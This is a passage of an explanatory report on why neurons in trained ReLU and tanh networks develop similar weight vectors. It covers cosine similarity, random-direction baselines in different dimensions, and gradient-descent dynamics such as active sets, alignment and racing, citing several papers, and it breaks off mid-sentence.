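# Similar weight vectors in trained neural networks: what the cosine similarity between neurons shows about the features they have learned

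## What does it mean for two neurons to have similar weight vectors?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own list of weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In many networks, several neurons that started with unrelated weights finish with weights in nearly the same proportions. A neuron's weights can be pictured as an arrow, called its weight vector, and the arrows of these neurons point in nearly the same direction.

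Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, call this gathering "condensation" and note that other groups have described it as weight clustering, alignment or directional convergence. They define it as neurons in one layer forming groups with similar outputs, but they usually measure it by comparing weights. It is natural to infer that neurons with similar weights have similar outputs, and this inference often goes unstated. So does the further inference that such neurons have learned the same feature of the data. Judging either inference requires precise definitions and some idea of how similar two weight vectors would be if nothing had brought them together.

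### A network with one hidden layer

Most of the theory concerns the smallest network in which the question arises. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Between input and output sits one layer of $m$ hidden neurons, and the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector of neuron $k$'s $d$ incoming weights, and $w_k \cdot x$ is its inner product with the input, the sum of the products of matching entries. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps this sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The output weight $a_k$ then scales the result's contribution to the network's output. Papers usually collect these weights into two matrices. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) sets out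 this notation, in which each hidden neuron corresponds to one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. Comparing weight vectors means comparing rows of the first matrix, without the output weights in the second.

Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to the total before the ReLU. Xu and colleagues append a 1 to every input and each neuron's bias to its weight vector, so the formula above still holds with one more dimension.

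A ReLU neuron gives zero on some inputs and a positive number on others. The training inputs in the second group are its active set,

$$A_k = \{\, i : w_k \cdot x_i > 0 \,\}.$$

Doubling the length of $w_k$ doesn't change the sign of $w_k \cdot x$ for any input $x$, so the active set depends only on the direction of $w_k$. This is one reason to focus on direction.

Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the outputs fit the examples, and each step moves every weight vector a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

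$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An example on which a neuron gives zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. A neuron with an empty active set therefore never moves, and Xu and colleagues find such static neurons in their simulations, still pointing wherever chance first put them.

Papers often use "pattern" and "feature" interchangeably, but this report distinguishes them. A pattern is a component that recurs across training inputs, such as an edge or the centre of a cluster. In a simple model of the data, each input is a pattern plus noise, $x_i = \mu_{p(i)} + \xi_i$, where $p(i)$ is the pattern that input $i$ contains. A feature is a direction $v$ that a neuron in the network has come to detect, meaning that $w_k \approx c\,v$ for some positive $c$. A feature need not match a pattern,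 since a neuron could settle on a mixture of two patterns, or on noise. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the neurons' weights as the learned features. In its experiments on two-layer networks trained on pairs of classes from three standard image collections, useful directions appeared within a few steps and then tightened into clusters.

### Measuring the angle

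Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A neuron with weights (3, 4) and another with weights (4, 3) have an inner product of 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling the second vector to (8, 6) doubles both the inner product and that vector's length, so the cosine stays at 0.96. The vector (4, −3) is perpendicular to (3, 4) and has a cosine of 0 with it, while (−3, −4) points in the opposite direction and has a cosine of −1. Cosine is not linear in the angle. Even at a cosine of 0.9, two vectors are about 26 degrees apart, and at 0.5 they are 60 degrees apart.

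This method also works for convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same weights to each small patch of the image. These weights form a grid, called the kernel, which can be written out as a vector. A 3×3 kernel on a greyscale image gives a vector of 9 numbers. If the input has several channels (colours, or the outputs of an earlier layer), the vector includes the weights for all of them.

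### Why a cosine of 1 is special for ReLU neurons

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number: $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for $c > 0$. Suppose two neurons point in exactly the same direction, so that one has weight vector $w$ and the other $c\,w$. Their joint contribution to the output is

$$a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x) = (c\,a_1 + a_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x).$$

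With $a_1 = 2$, $c = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, the pair gives the same output as a single neuron with output weight 7 on every input, not only on the training data. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) uses this identity to shrink networks by merging parallel neurons, and extends it to fully connected networks of any depth whose activation function scales the way ReLU does. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows that parallel neurons can be merged continuously without changing the training objective at any point.

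One ReLU neuron can compute anything that twenty parallel ones can compute together. Parallel neurons can also cancel each other. If two neurons have output weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the first neuron's input weights are $c$ times the second's, they cancel when $c\,a_1 + a_2 = 0$. A direction that looks important in the weights then has no effect on the output.

The sign of the cosine matters too. Neurons with weight vectors $w$ and $-w$ are active on opposite halves of the input space, so neither can replace the other, whatever its output weights. The bias also matters. ReLU($z$ − 1) and ReLU($z$ − 5) have parallel weights but different thresholds, so they can't be combined into one neuron. Including the bias in the weight vector distinguishes them, but it makes the cosine depend on the units of the input, since the constant 1 appended to the input is large relative to pixel values in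 one scaling and negligible in another.

In practice the cosine is never exactly 1. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) bounds the error from merging neurons that are only nearly parallel. If $k$ neurons with output weights of ±1 all lie close to one reference neuron, then at most two neurons, one along the reference direction and one along its opposite, can replace them. The mean squared error over normally distributed inputs is of order $k^2(\Delta^{2/5} + \alpha^2)$ times the squared length of the reference vector, where $\Delta$ measures the gap in direction and $\alpha$ the gap in bias. The bound guarantees that nearly parallel neurons are nearly interchangeable, but it shrinks slowly as $\Delta$ decreases, and it grows with $k$.

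When one bias-free ReLU neuron replaces another with a weight vector of equal length, and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the error depends on the cosine similarity between their weight vectors. At 0.99, the mean squared error is about 2% of the original neuron's mean squared output. At 0.9, it is about 18%. A cosine similarity of 0.9 is close enough for some purposes, but many swaps at that level would noticeably change a network's outputs.

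None of this holds in full for other activation functions. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which was long a standard choice and remains common in experiments on condensation, rises steeply near zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. At $z$ = 0.1, tanh(2$z$) is about 1.98 times tanh($z$), but at $z$ = 2 it is only 1.04 times as large, so no fixed output weight turns one into the other. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on a 1992 theorem of Sussmann to show when two tanh neurons can be merged. Apart from neurons that contribute nothing or only a constant, two can be merged exactly when their incoming weights and biases are equal, or become equal after every sign in one neuron is flipped. Weight vectors that share a direction must therefore also have the same length. The sign flip is allowed because tanh(−$z$) =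 −tanh($z$), so changing the sign of the output weight compensates for it.

Xu and colleagues say that parallel tanh neurons can be merged only approximately. The approximation is good when the neurons' total inputs are small, because tanh is then close to a straight line, but it fails between the straight and flat parts of the curve. For a tanh network, it therefore makes sense to look at the absolute value of the cosine and to check the lengths of the weight vectors. For a ReLU network, the sign of the cosine matters and the lengths can be ignored.

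### Two neurons or two inputs?

"Feature resemblance" can also mean similarity between a network's internal representations of two inputs. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) use it this way in *Feature Resemblance*. They study when a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, will transfer an attribute from one entity to another that shares some property with it. They take two entities with perpendicular input vectors $a$ and $a'$, multiply both by the same trained matrix $V$, and prove that under their training conditions the cosine between $Va$ and $Va'$ approaches 1.

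Comparing the representations of two inputs involves applying the same weight matrix to both. Comparing the weight vectors of two neurons involves only two rows of that matrix and no inputs, so the two comparisons can give completely different results. Suppose a layer has three neurons with weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair of weight vectors is perpendicular, but the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0.1) pass through the layer unchanged, and their representations have a cosine similarity above 0.99.

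In one extreme case, similar weight vectors do make the representations of inputs similar. If all the weight vectors in a layer point in a single direction $w$, the layer's output depends on the input $x$ only through $w \cdot x$, and all inputs that activate the neurons get parallel representations whether or not the inputs have anything in common. In less extreme cases, evidence about one kind of similarity is weak evidence about the other. From here on, similarity means similarity between the weight vectors of two neurons.

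### How large a cosine is surprising?

Two random directions in a plane are often fairly close together, but in a space of a thousand dimensions they almost never are. The natural baseline for a measured cosine is therefore the distribution of cosines between random directions in a space with the same number of dimensions. A freshly initialized network provides an example, because its weights are usually drawn independently from a normal distribution.

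*Mining hidden knowledge*, a paper on biomedical embeddings, gives a short derivation of the spread of that distribution. If we fix one vector and choose the axes so that it lies along the first, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all $d$ coordinates sum to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The mean cosine is 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

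For a network that takes 32×32 colour images as input, $d$ = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3072, and the cosine between two random weight vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.018. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore eleven standard deviations above the mean. For a single-channel 3×3 kernel, $d$ = 9 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so a cosine of 0.2 is well within the range expected by chance.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets a threshold at three standard deviations of the cosine between random vectors, or 0.108 at 768 dimensions. This works well in high dimensions but fails in low ones. At $d$ = 9, three standard deviations is exactly 1, which no pair of kernels can exceed. Small kernels therefore require the full distribution, which Watanabe (2022) gives in *Detecting (non)parallel evolution in multidimensional spaces*. That paper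 is for biologists who compare the evolutionary paths of lineages, a problem with the same geometry. The probability density of a cosine $r$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $(1 - r^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. At $d$ = 9 this becomes $\tfrac{35}{32}(1 - r^2)^3$, and the chance that a random pair exceeds 0.8 in absolute value is about 0.0055.

That chance is small for any one pair, but a layer has many pairs. A layer with 32 such kernels, the size Xu and colleagues use in one of their experiments on handwritten digits, has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. By chance alone, two or three of them should have a cosine similarity above 0.8 in absolute value, and about 70 should be above 0.5. The table shows how sharply the count depends on dimension.

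| Dimension | Standard deviation of the cosine | Expected pairs, out of 496, beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 28 |
| 9 (3×3 kernel, one channel) | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 27 (3×3 kernel, three colours) | 0.19 | under 0.001 |
| 3072 (32×32 colour image) | 0.018 | effectively 0 |

Wide layers have the same problem with counting even when the dimension is high. A thousand neurons make 499,500 pairs, and at $d$ = 3072 about 1,350 of these will lie beyond three standard deviations by chance, though only just beyond. Hardly any random layer of that size contains a pair above 0.1. It is a mistake to pick out the most similar pair in a layer and test it as though it were the only one.

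The 496 cosines also can't be treated as separate observations in an ordinary t-test. Watanabe points out that pairwise angles are in general not independent, because each vector belongs to many pairs. He recommends a test on the sum of all the squared cosines. For 32 random kernels in 9 dimensions, that sum should be about 55, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the test could detect even a moderate concentration across the whole layer when no individual pair is unusually similar. In dimensions this low, he advises simulating the baseline instead of relying on the large-sample formula. Because squaring removes the sign, the test cannot distinguish a layer with one shared direction from a layer split between two opposite ones.

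### When the baseline itself moves

The $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule assumes that all directions are equally likely. This assumption may not hold for weight vectors in a trained network, even when no two neurons have anything particular in common.

Suppose first that the weights vary more along some directions than others. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, checked the rule on 300-dimensional word vectors after rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. The inverse of the variance of the cosines came out at 310, close to the true 300. Without the rescaling, they argue, the cosines should spread more widely, and the same inverse then serves as an effective dimension. For variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ it is roughly

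$$d_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}.$$

If one of nine directions has variance 4 and the rest have variance 1, the effective number of dimensions is (4 + 8)²/(16 + 8) = 144/24 = 6, compared with 9 if all the variances were equal.

Real kernels are less evenly spread than that. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3×3 kernels from 647 publicly available models and measured how evenly each layer's kernels spread over the nine possible directions. They used an entropy that is 0 when one direction accounts for all the variation and 0.95 when all nine contribute equally. The average over layers was 0.69, and it fell with depth from about 0.75 to 0.5. These values correspond to about five equally used directions on average and about three in the deepest layers. With five dimensions, 28 of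 496 pairs would be expected by chance to have a cosine similarity beyond ±0.8, ten times as many as the naive calculation predicts.

The conversion is rough because the kernels in the collection are mostly single-channel slices of longer weight vectors, and the method subtracts the average kernel first. Gavrikov and Keuper also read low entropy as redundancy, a sign that a layer's kernels have become structurally alike. If training confined the kernels to three directions, a three-dimensional baseline discounts part of the similarity it is meant to help detect. The full nine dimensions are therefore the right baseline for testing whether training has made neurons more alike than they were at the start, while the effective dimension is fairer for testing whether two particular neurons share something beyond the general shape of their layer.

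Unequal variances widen the distribution but leave its centre at zero. A component common to all the neurons moves the centre. Write each weight vector as $w_k = m + v_k$, with $m$ the same for every neuron and the $v_k$ random, independent and of typical length $s$. In high dimensions the $v_k$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $m$, and every pair has a cosine of about

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + s^2}.$$

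When the common part is as long as the individual part, all the cosines are near 0.5, and adding dimensions doesn't lower them. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) proves a special case. If the entries of two vectors are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their cosine tends to 0.75 as the dimension grows, whereas it tends to 0 if the entries are drawn between −1 and 1. The vectors are equally random in both cases, and the first cosine is higher only because the entries have an average above zero.

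As the offset shared by a set of vectors grows, the vectors narrow into a cone, their average cosine tends to 1, and the variance of the cosines tends to 0 (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020). An estimate of dimension based only on that variance would be enormous, even though the vectors all point in almost the same direction. *ABID* therefore estimates the dimension of data from the average squared cosine instead.

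Trained networks produce such cones, at least among their representations of inputs. In *One-step Noisy Label Mitigation*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) fed randomly generated pairs through CLIP and ALIGN, two models that place images and text in a common space. The average cosine was 0.215 for CLIP and 0.087 for ALIGN, whereas random directions would average zero. To correct for this, they subtract the average before interpreting any individual score.

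The corresponding step for weight vectors is to subtract the layer's mean vector, or to compare each cosine with the layer's average. Either makes sense when the common component is a nuisance, such as overall brightness that all the neurons pick up from their shared training data. But if every neuron in the layer has learned the same pattern, the mean vector is that pattern, and subtracting it would reduce the cosines to chance level even though the neurons are nearly identical.

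## Why does gradient descent pull together neurons that fire on the same inputs?

Gradient descent changes a neuron's weight vector only by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. Very little about the neuron itself affects which inputs are added or subtracted, or how much of each.

Take the squared loss

$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2, \qquad r_i = y_i - f(x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct output for input $x_i$, and the residual $r_i$ is the amount by which the network's output falls short of it. A small change in $w_k$ alters $f(x_i)$ only if neuron $k$ is active on $x_i$, and then at the rate $a_k x_i$, because ReLU has slope 1 above zero and slope 0 below. The gradient step is therefore

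$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\, a_k D_k, \qquad D_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A_k} r_i\, x_i.$$

The residuals come from the whole network and are the same for every neuron. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) points out that $D_k$ depends on neuron $k$ only through its active set. So two neurons that fire on the same inputs have the same $D_k$, even if their weight vectors are far apart. Using a different loss changes only the residuals $r_i$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the residual is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probability.

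### Two neurons with the same active set

If two neurons fire on the same inputs and have the same fixed output weight, every gradient step adds the same vector to both of their weight vectors, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. Their directions still converge, because the part the vectors share grows while the difference stays fixed.

Let both initial vectors have length $s$, and let the common part that training has added have length $g$. If the initial vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the common part, the inner product of the trained vectors is $g^2$ and each has squared length $g^2 + s^2$, so

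$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{g^2}{g^2 + s^2}.$$

This gives 0.01 when $g$ is a tenth of $s$, 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.99 when $g$ is ten times $s$. The same formula applies to a component shared by a whole layer, except that here the component comes from training. Neurons with larger initial weights have to move further to reach a given cosine.

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a weight vector always has a positive inner product with the inputs in its own active set, because that is the condition for firing on them. With 100 perpendicular active inputs in 3072 dimensions, the cosine between a random weight vector and the sum of those inputs is about 0.14. This overlap makes the formula slightly off early in training, and the error fades as $g$ grows.

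Unequal output weights slow the convergence. If one neuron has added a common part of length $10s$ and the other only $s$, their cosine is 0.70. If the output weights have opposite signs, the same $D_k$ pushes the neurons in opposite directions. When those weights are also equal in size, the cosine becomes $-g^2/(g^2+s^2)$, which approaches −1 as $g$ grows.

In an extreme case from the simulations in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, neurons start in pairs with identical incoming weights and biases but opposite output weights, so each pair has a cosine similarity of 1. In the first step, a penalty on large weights, tuned for the proof, exactly cancels the starting weights, so the new weights come only from the gradient. After that step, each pair has a cosine similarity of −1.

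Gradient descent usually trains the output weights too, but Boursier and colleagues show that, in a common theoretical set-up, each one keeps its initial sign. In the limit of very small steps, $a_k^2$ and $\|w_k\|^2$ always grow or shrink by the same amount. If $|a_k| = \|w_k\|$ at the start, the two stay equal and never reach zero, so $a_k$ cannot change sign. Random initialization therefore determines which neurons have positive output weights and which have negative ones throughout training.

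### Partly overlapping active sets

Most pairs of neurons share some of their active inputs and differ on others. Let their active sets be $A$ and $B$. Suppose that all inputs are perpendicular and equally long, all residuals have the same size, the output weights have the same sign, and the initial weights are negligible. Then $w_1$ is proportional to a sum over $A$ and $w_2$ to a sum over $B$. Only examples in both sets contribute to the inner product, and

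$$\cos(w_1, w_2) \to \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

Suppose each neuron fires on a random half of 200 perpendicular inputs. $A$ and $B$ then have 100 members each and share about 50, so the cosine is about 0.5. In 3072 dimensions, that is about 28 standard deviations above the random baseline, and the pair would easily pass a test against random directions. But perpendicular inputs have no common pattern for the neurons to have learned, and the two neurons share only half of their training examples. If the residuals differ in size, the same formula holds with each example weighted by its squared residual.

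At the other extreme, neurons that never fire on the same input have a cosine of 0 here. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that once no two neurons fire on the same example and the set of examples each fires on has stopped changing, each neuron trains like a separate linear model on its own examples.

The argument so far holds the active sets fixed, but in a real network they change, because each step changes $w_k$ and with it the sign of $w_k \cdot x_i$ for some inputs. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* for perpendicular inputs and vanishingly small initial weights. In this case, only the gradient from $x_i$ itself can change a neuron's response to $x_i$. The response grows if the output weight and the residual have the same sign, but if they have opposite signs,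 it falls to zero and the example leaves the active set for good. Each neuron therefore keeps only the examples whose labels match the sign of its output weight. Two neurons that were initially active on random halves of the data still share about half of their remaining examples, so their cosine is still about 0.5 when the labels are of similar size.

But the similarity produced by overlapping active sets can disappear by the end of training. The first neuron to grow fits all of its remaining examples, and their residuals vanish. The others then turn towards the examples that no neuron has fitted yet. If the first neuron fitted $A$, the second turns towards the sum over the part of $B$ outside $A$, which is perpendicular to the first neuron, and their cosine drops from 0.5 to 0. In this limit, all the neurons that eventually grow are perpendicular to one another, unless some had identical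 active sets from the start. Town and colleagues expect those neurons to align and grow together. In their example run, with six neurons and 64 inputs, the loss drops suddenly as the neurons fit successive sets of examples, at the times the theory predicts.

Assuming that inputs are perpendicular is restrictive because it keeps each example's influence separate. Boursier and colleagues find that without this assumption, neurons' weight vectors can keep changing direction as they grow.

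### When the inputs share a pattern

Images of the same kind of object have features in common, so they are not perpendicular, and the common part accumulates in $D_k$. Suppose each input is a common pattern plus noise, $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, with the noise vectors perpendicular to the pattern and to one another. Let the pattern account for only 9% of each input's squared length. Two neurons again fire on 100 inputs each, with equal residuals. Summing over 100 inputs multiplies the pattern's length by 100 but the noise's by only 10, so the pattern dominates the sum. If the active sets share half their members, the cosine is about 0.95 instead of 0.5. If they share none, it is still about 0.91. Neurons can therefore develop similar weights by firing on different inputs that contain the same pattern, as well as by firing on the same inputs.

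*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* proves a version of this with many patterns at once. Each input is a sum of patterns from a fixed list, and its label depends on how many of a few relevant patterns it contains. Whether a randomly initialized neuron fires depends on all the patterns together, so any single pattern has little effect. The inputs that activate the neuron therefore contain each pattern about as often as the full dataset does. In the first gradient, relevant patterns appear in proportion to their correlation with the label, while background patterns nearly cancel. As a result, even neurons that fire on quite different inputs receive updates in roughly the same direction, the sum of the relevant patterns, with a sign set by each neuron's output weight.

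The simulation used 100 patterns, five of them relevant, in 500 dimensions. The label depended on whether an input contained an odd number of relevant patterns. After one gradient step, some weight vectors had begun to cluster around the sum of the five patterns or its negative, but a classifier trained on the neurons' outputs was about 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. After the second step, the cosines with that sum exceeded 0.99 and accuracy was about 100%. The first step did worse because each of the 95 background patterns added a small error to the gradient, and together these errors could outweigh the signal from the relevant patterns.

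When the researchers instead made every pattern present or absent independently with equal probability, test accuracy stayed close to chance. No single pattern then correlates with an odd-or-even label, so the first gradients don't move the neurons in a common direction. The neurons, labelling rule and training procedure were unchanged, so this is good evidence that the shared direction came from the structure of the data.

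Shi, Wei and Liang, in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, turn the argument into a general one. For a neuron with weights $w$ and threshold $b$, and labels $y = \pm 1$, they define the simplified gradient vector

$$G(w, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot x > b)\,\big],$$

the average of label times input over the inputs on which the neuron fires. This is $D_k$ at the start of training, up to a constant, when the network's output is zero and the residuals depend only on the labels. A direction counts as a gradient feature if the vector $G$ of a random neuron falls inside a narrow cone around it with probability at least $p$, and is long enough to stand out from noise. In their illustration, with data in three clusters, the vectors $G$ fall into three cones, each centred on the direction of one cluster.

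A wide network has many neurons and there are few gradient directions in the data, so many neurons must share a direction. For a network with $4m$ neurons, they prove that with high probability, each gradient feature on a given finite list has at least $mp/4$ neurons whose first gradients point close to it. With 4,000 neurons and $p = 0.1$, that is at least 25 neurons per feature. The lemma covers only gradients, and the weight vectors themselves become similar only once the gradient outweighs the starting weights, as $g$ had to outgrow $s$ above.

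### Gating, alignment, unlocking and racing

Early gradients show which directions neurons move in while the network's output has barely changed. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) follows individual neurons from that stage until the loss falls. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and sorts inputs into two classes. It has two outputs, which the softmax function converts into probabilities, so each neuron has two output weights instead of one.

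Pinson starts from gating, which means that only the inputs in a neuron's active set affect its training. The neuron is linear on that set, so its training is simple as long as the set doesn't change.

The first of Pinson's three principles is mutual alignment. Because the two predicted probabilities add up to 1, any error that raises one output must lower the other by the same amount. The output weights therefore turn towards one of two directions, raising the first class and lowering the second or the reverse. A neuron whose incoming weights lie closer to the sum of its active class-1 inputs will come to support class 1. Its incoming weights then turn towards

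$$\sum_{i \in A_k,\ \text{class 1}} x_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in A_k,\ \text{class 2}} x_i,$$

and towards the opposite vector if it supports class 2. This is the direction of $D_k$ again, with residuals of equal size because every predicted probability is still near one half.

Neurons that start with similar weights have similar active sets and so similar targets. Pinson conjectures that as these neurons turn towards their targets, their active sets become more alike, which brings the targets closer still, until the whole group has one active set and one target. The rest of the explanation depends on this conjecture. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a small case, in which two neurons with small enough initial weights both turn quickly towards the same direction, provided neither starts out pointing almost exactly away from it. In the model that *Feature Purification* (2020)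 analyses, active sets change so much that they have little correlation with their initial state by the time accuracy begins to rise above 50%.

A group's target can also shift once the loss drops, because the residuals are no longer equal. The shift depends on finer statistics of the active inputs, first their variances and then higher moments. In Pinson's experiment on a simple artificial dataset of four clusters, the neurons kept their initial alignment, but the theory predicts that they will change direction again on more complex data.

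The second principle, unlocking, concerns the lengths of the weights. Let $\delta$ be the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and its target. The update splits into a part that turns the vector, proportional to $\sin\delta$, and a part that lengthens it, proportional to $\cos\delta$. At 90 degrees the neuron turns without growing. As it approaches the target, growth takes over. Write the neuron's size as the length of its incoming weights times the length of its output weights. If $\delta$ hardly changes while the size grows, the size increases roughly as

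$$e^{\,c\,t\cos\delta},$$

where $t$ is training time and $c$ depends on the learning rate and on the length of the target vector.

The third principle is racing, which happens among neurons with the same target. Those closest to it grow fastest and do most to reduce the error. This shrinks the residuals for the whole group, so the neurons that have barely grown then receive only small updates. A few neurons end up large, and the rest stay small enough to remove. Pinson uses this to explain "lottery tickets", small parts of a large network that can be trained alone, from their original starting weights, to about the same accuracy as the whole network. In this explanation, a winning ticket is a set of neurons that began close to their targets.

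Different groups of neurons align at different speeds. In the four-cluster example, the clusters had centres of different lengths, and the loss dropped four times as four groups of neurons aligned one after another. Removing small neurons too early could therefore remove a whole group that has not started growing.

The size of the advantage a neuron gets from starting closer to the target direction is less clear than Pinson's formula suggests. The formula treats $\delta$ as constant, so the ratio between two neurons' sizes grows exponentially for as long as the loss stays high. But when the target is fixed, each update adds only a multiple of it to the weight vector and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the vector must double in length to halve a small angle to the target. A neuron that starts further away turns toward the target as it grows, and soon grows at nearly the same rate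 as one that started closer. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reaches this conclusion for networks trained to imitate another network, where all neurons grow at a common rate and their relative sizes depend on how strongly each was growing at the start.

In the simplest case, with a fixed target and a single output weight that starts with the same magnitude as the incoming weight vector, a neuron's final size is proportional to $(1 + \cos\delta_0)^2$, where $\delta_0$ is its starting angle to the target. A neuron that starts at a cosine of 0.2 therefore finishes 2.25 times as large as one that starts at −0.2. This gap lasts but doesn't keep growing. It can be much larger when the incoming weights start much longer than the output weights, as in Pinson's experiments, where each neuron has 1,024 incoming weights and two output weights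 with the same initial spread. So the disparity Pinson describes can be real even if the exponential formula overstates how it builds up.

Pinson tested the theory on greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with aeroplanes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. The first network had 250 neurons with very small initial weights and was trained on 200 images. Its neurons aligned strongly. Merging all neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. The neurons' initial angles to the target largely predicted which neurons would end up largest, and their angles after 500 steps predicted this very well.

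With a more conventional initial scale (a standard deviation of 0.01), alignment was weaker and merging neurons affected the loss. Raising the number of images to 2,000 at that scale strengthened the alignment again, but merging the neurons still affected the loss. The angles remained predictive in both cases. The finding that 100 neurons could be merged with almost no effect on the loss therefore comes from one small task with unusually small initial weights.

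The cosines in this experiment also compare total parameter vectors, which combine a neuron's incoming and output weights. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and opposite output weights, and the incoming and output vectors are equal in length, their cosine is 0 by this measure but 1 by the measure used so far, which compares only incoming weights. Pinson's measure is better suited to merging because it distinguishes neurons that push the output in opposite directions, but its values can't be compared directly with cosines of incoming weights.

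We also can't tell from the final cosines whether shared active sets caused the alignment, because neurons with parallel weights and matching biases fire on the same inputs whatever made them parallel. The overlap formula gives a rough idea of how strict a threshold of 0.999 is. If the 200 images were perpendicular and each neuron fired on 100 of them, two neurons with 99 images in common would have a cosine of 0.99, so only neurons with identical active sets would meet the threshold. Photographs are far from perpendicular, so neurons with somewhat different active sets could meet it too.

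## When does training bring neurons to shared directions, and how fast?

In Pinson's experiment, neurons aligned strongly when the initial weights were very small and less strongly at a conventional scale. Neurons that start with very small weights can finish turning before they are large enough to affect the network's output. While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so each residual stays close to its label $y_i$, and the pull $D_k$ on a neuron stays nearly constant as long as the neuron's active set doesn't change.

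### Turning before growing

In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, a neuron's weight vector and output weight follow

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = a_k D_k, \qquad \frac{da_k}{dt} = w_k \cdot D_k,$$

where the training time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Both $\|w_k\|^2$ and $a_k^2$ change at the rate $2a_k(w_k \cdot D_k)$, which explains the balance noted earlier: the difference $a_k^2 - \|w_k\|^2$ is conserved.

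Suppose a neuron starts with $a_k = \|w_k\|$, so that the two stay equal, and let $\delta$ be the angle between $w_k$ and $D_k$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\|w_k\| = \|D_k\|\cos\delta, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\|D_k\|\sin\delta.$$

Neither right-hand side contains the neuron's own length, so making all the initial weights a thousand times smaller doesn't slow the turning. It does delay when the neurons begin to change the output.

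If the pull has length 1, a neuron that already points along it grows like $e^t$, so a weight vector of length $10^{-4}$ takes $\ln(10^4) \approx 9.2$ time units to reach length 1. A neuron that starts perpendicular to the pull comes within 6 degrees of it after only 3 time units, when its length is still about 0.001. Two such neurons then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, even if they started on opposite sides of the pull. Each contributes about a millionth to the output on an input of length 1, and a thousand of them contribute about a thousandth, so the residuals have hardly changed.

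If the neuron starts at length 0.5 instead, it reaches length 1 after 1.3 time units, when it is still 30 degrees from the direction of the pull. Two neurons that started on opposite sides of that direction are then 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), and the residuals have already begun to change.

### Where the neurons stop turning

As a neuron turns, some inputs enter its active set and others leave, so the pull changes too. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, worked out where this process ends. With the squared loss and an output near zero, their argument uses the function

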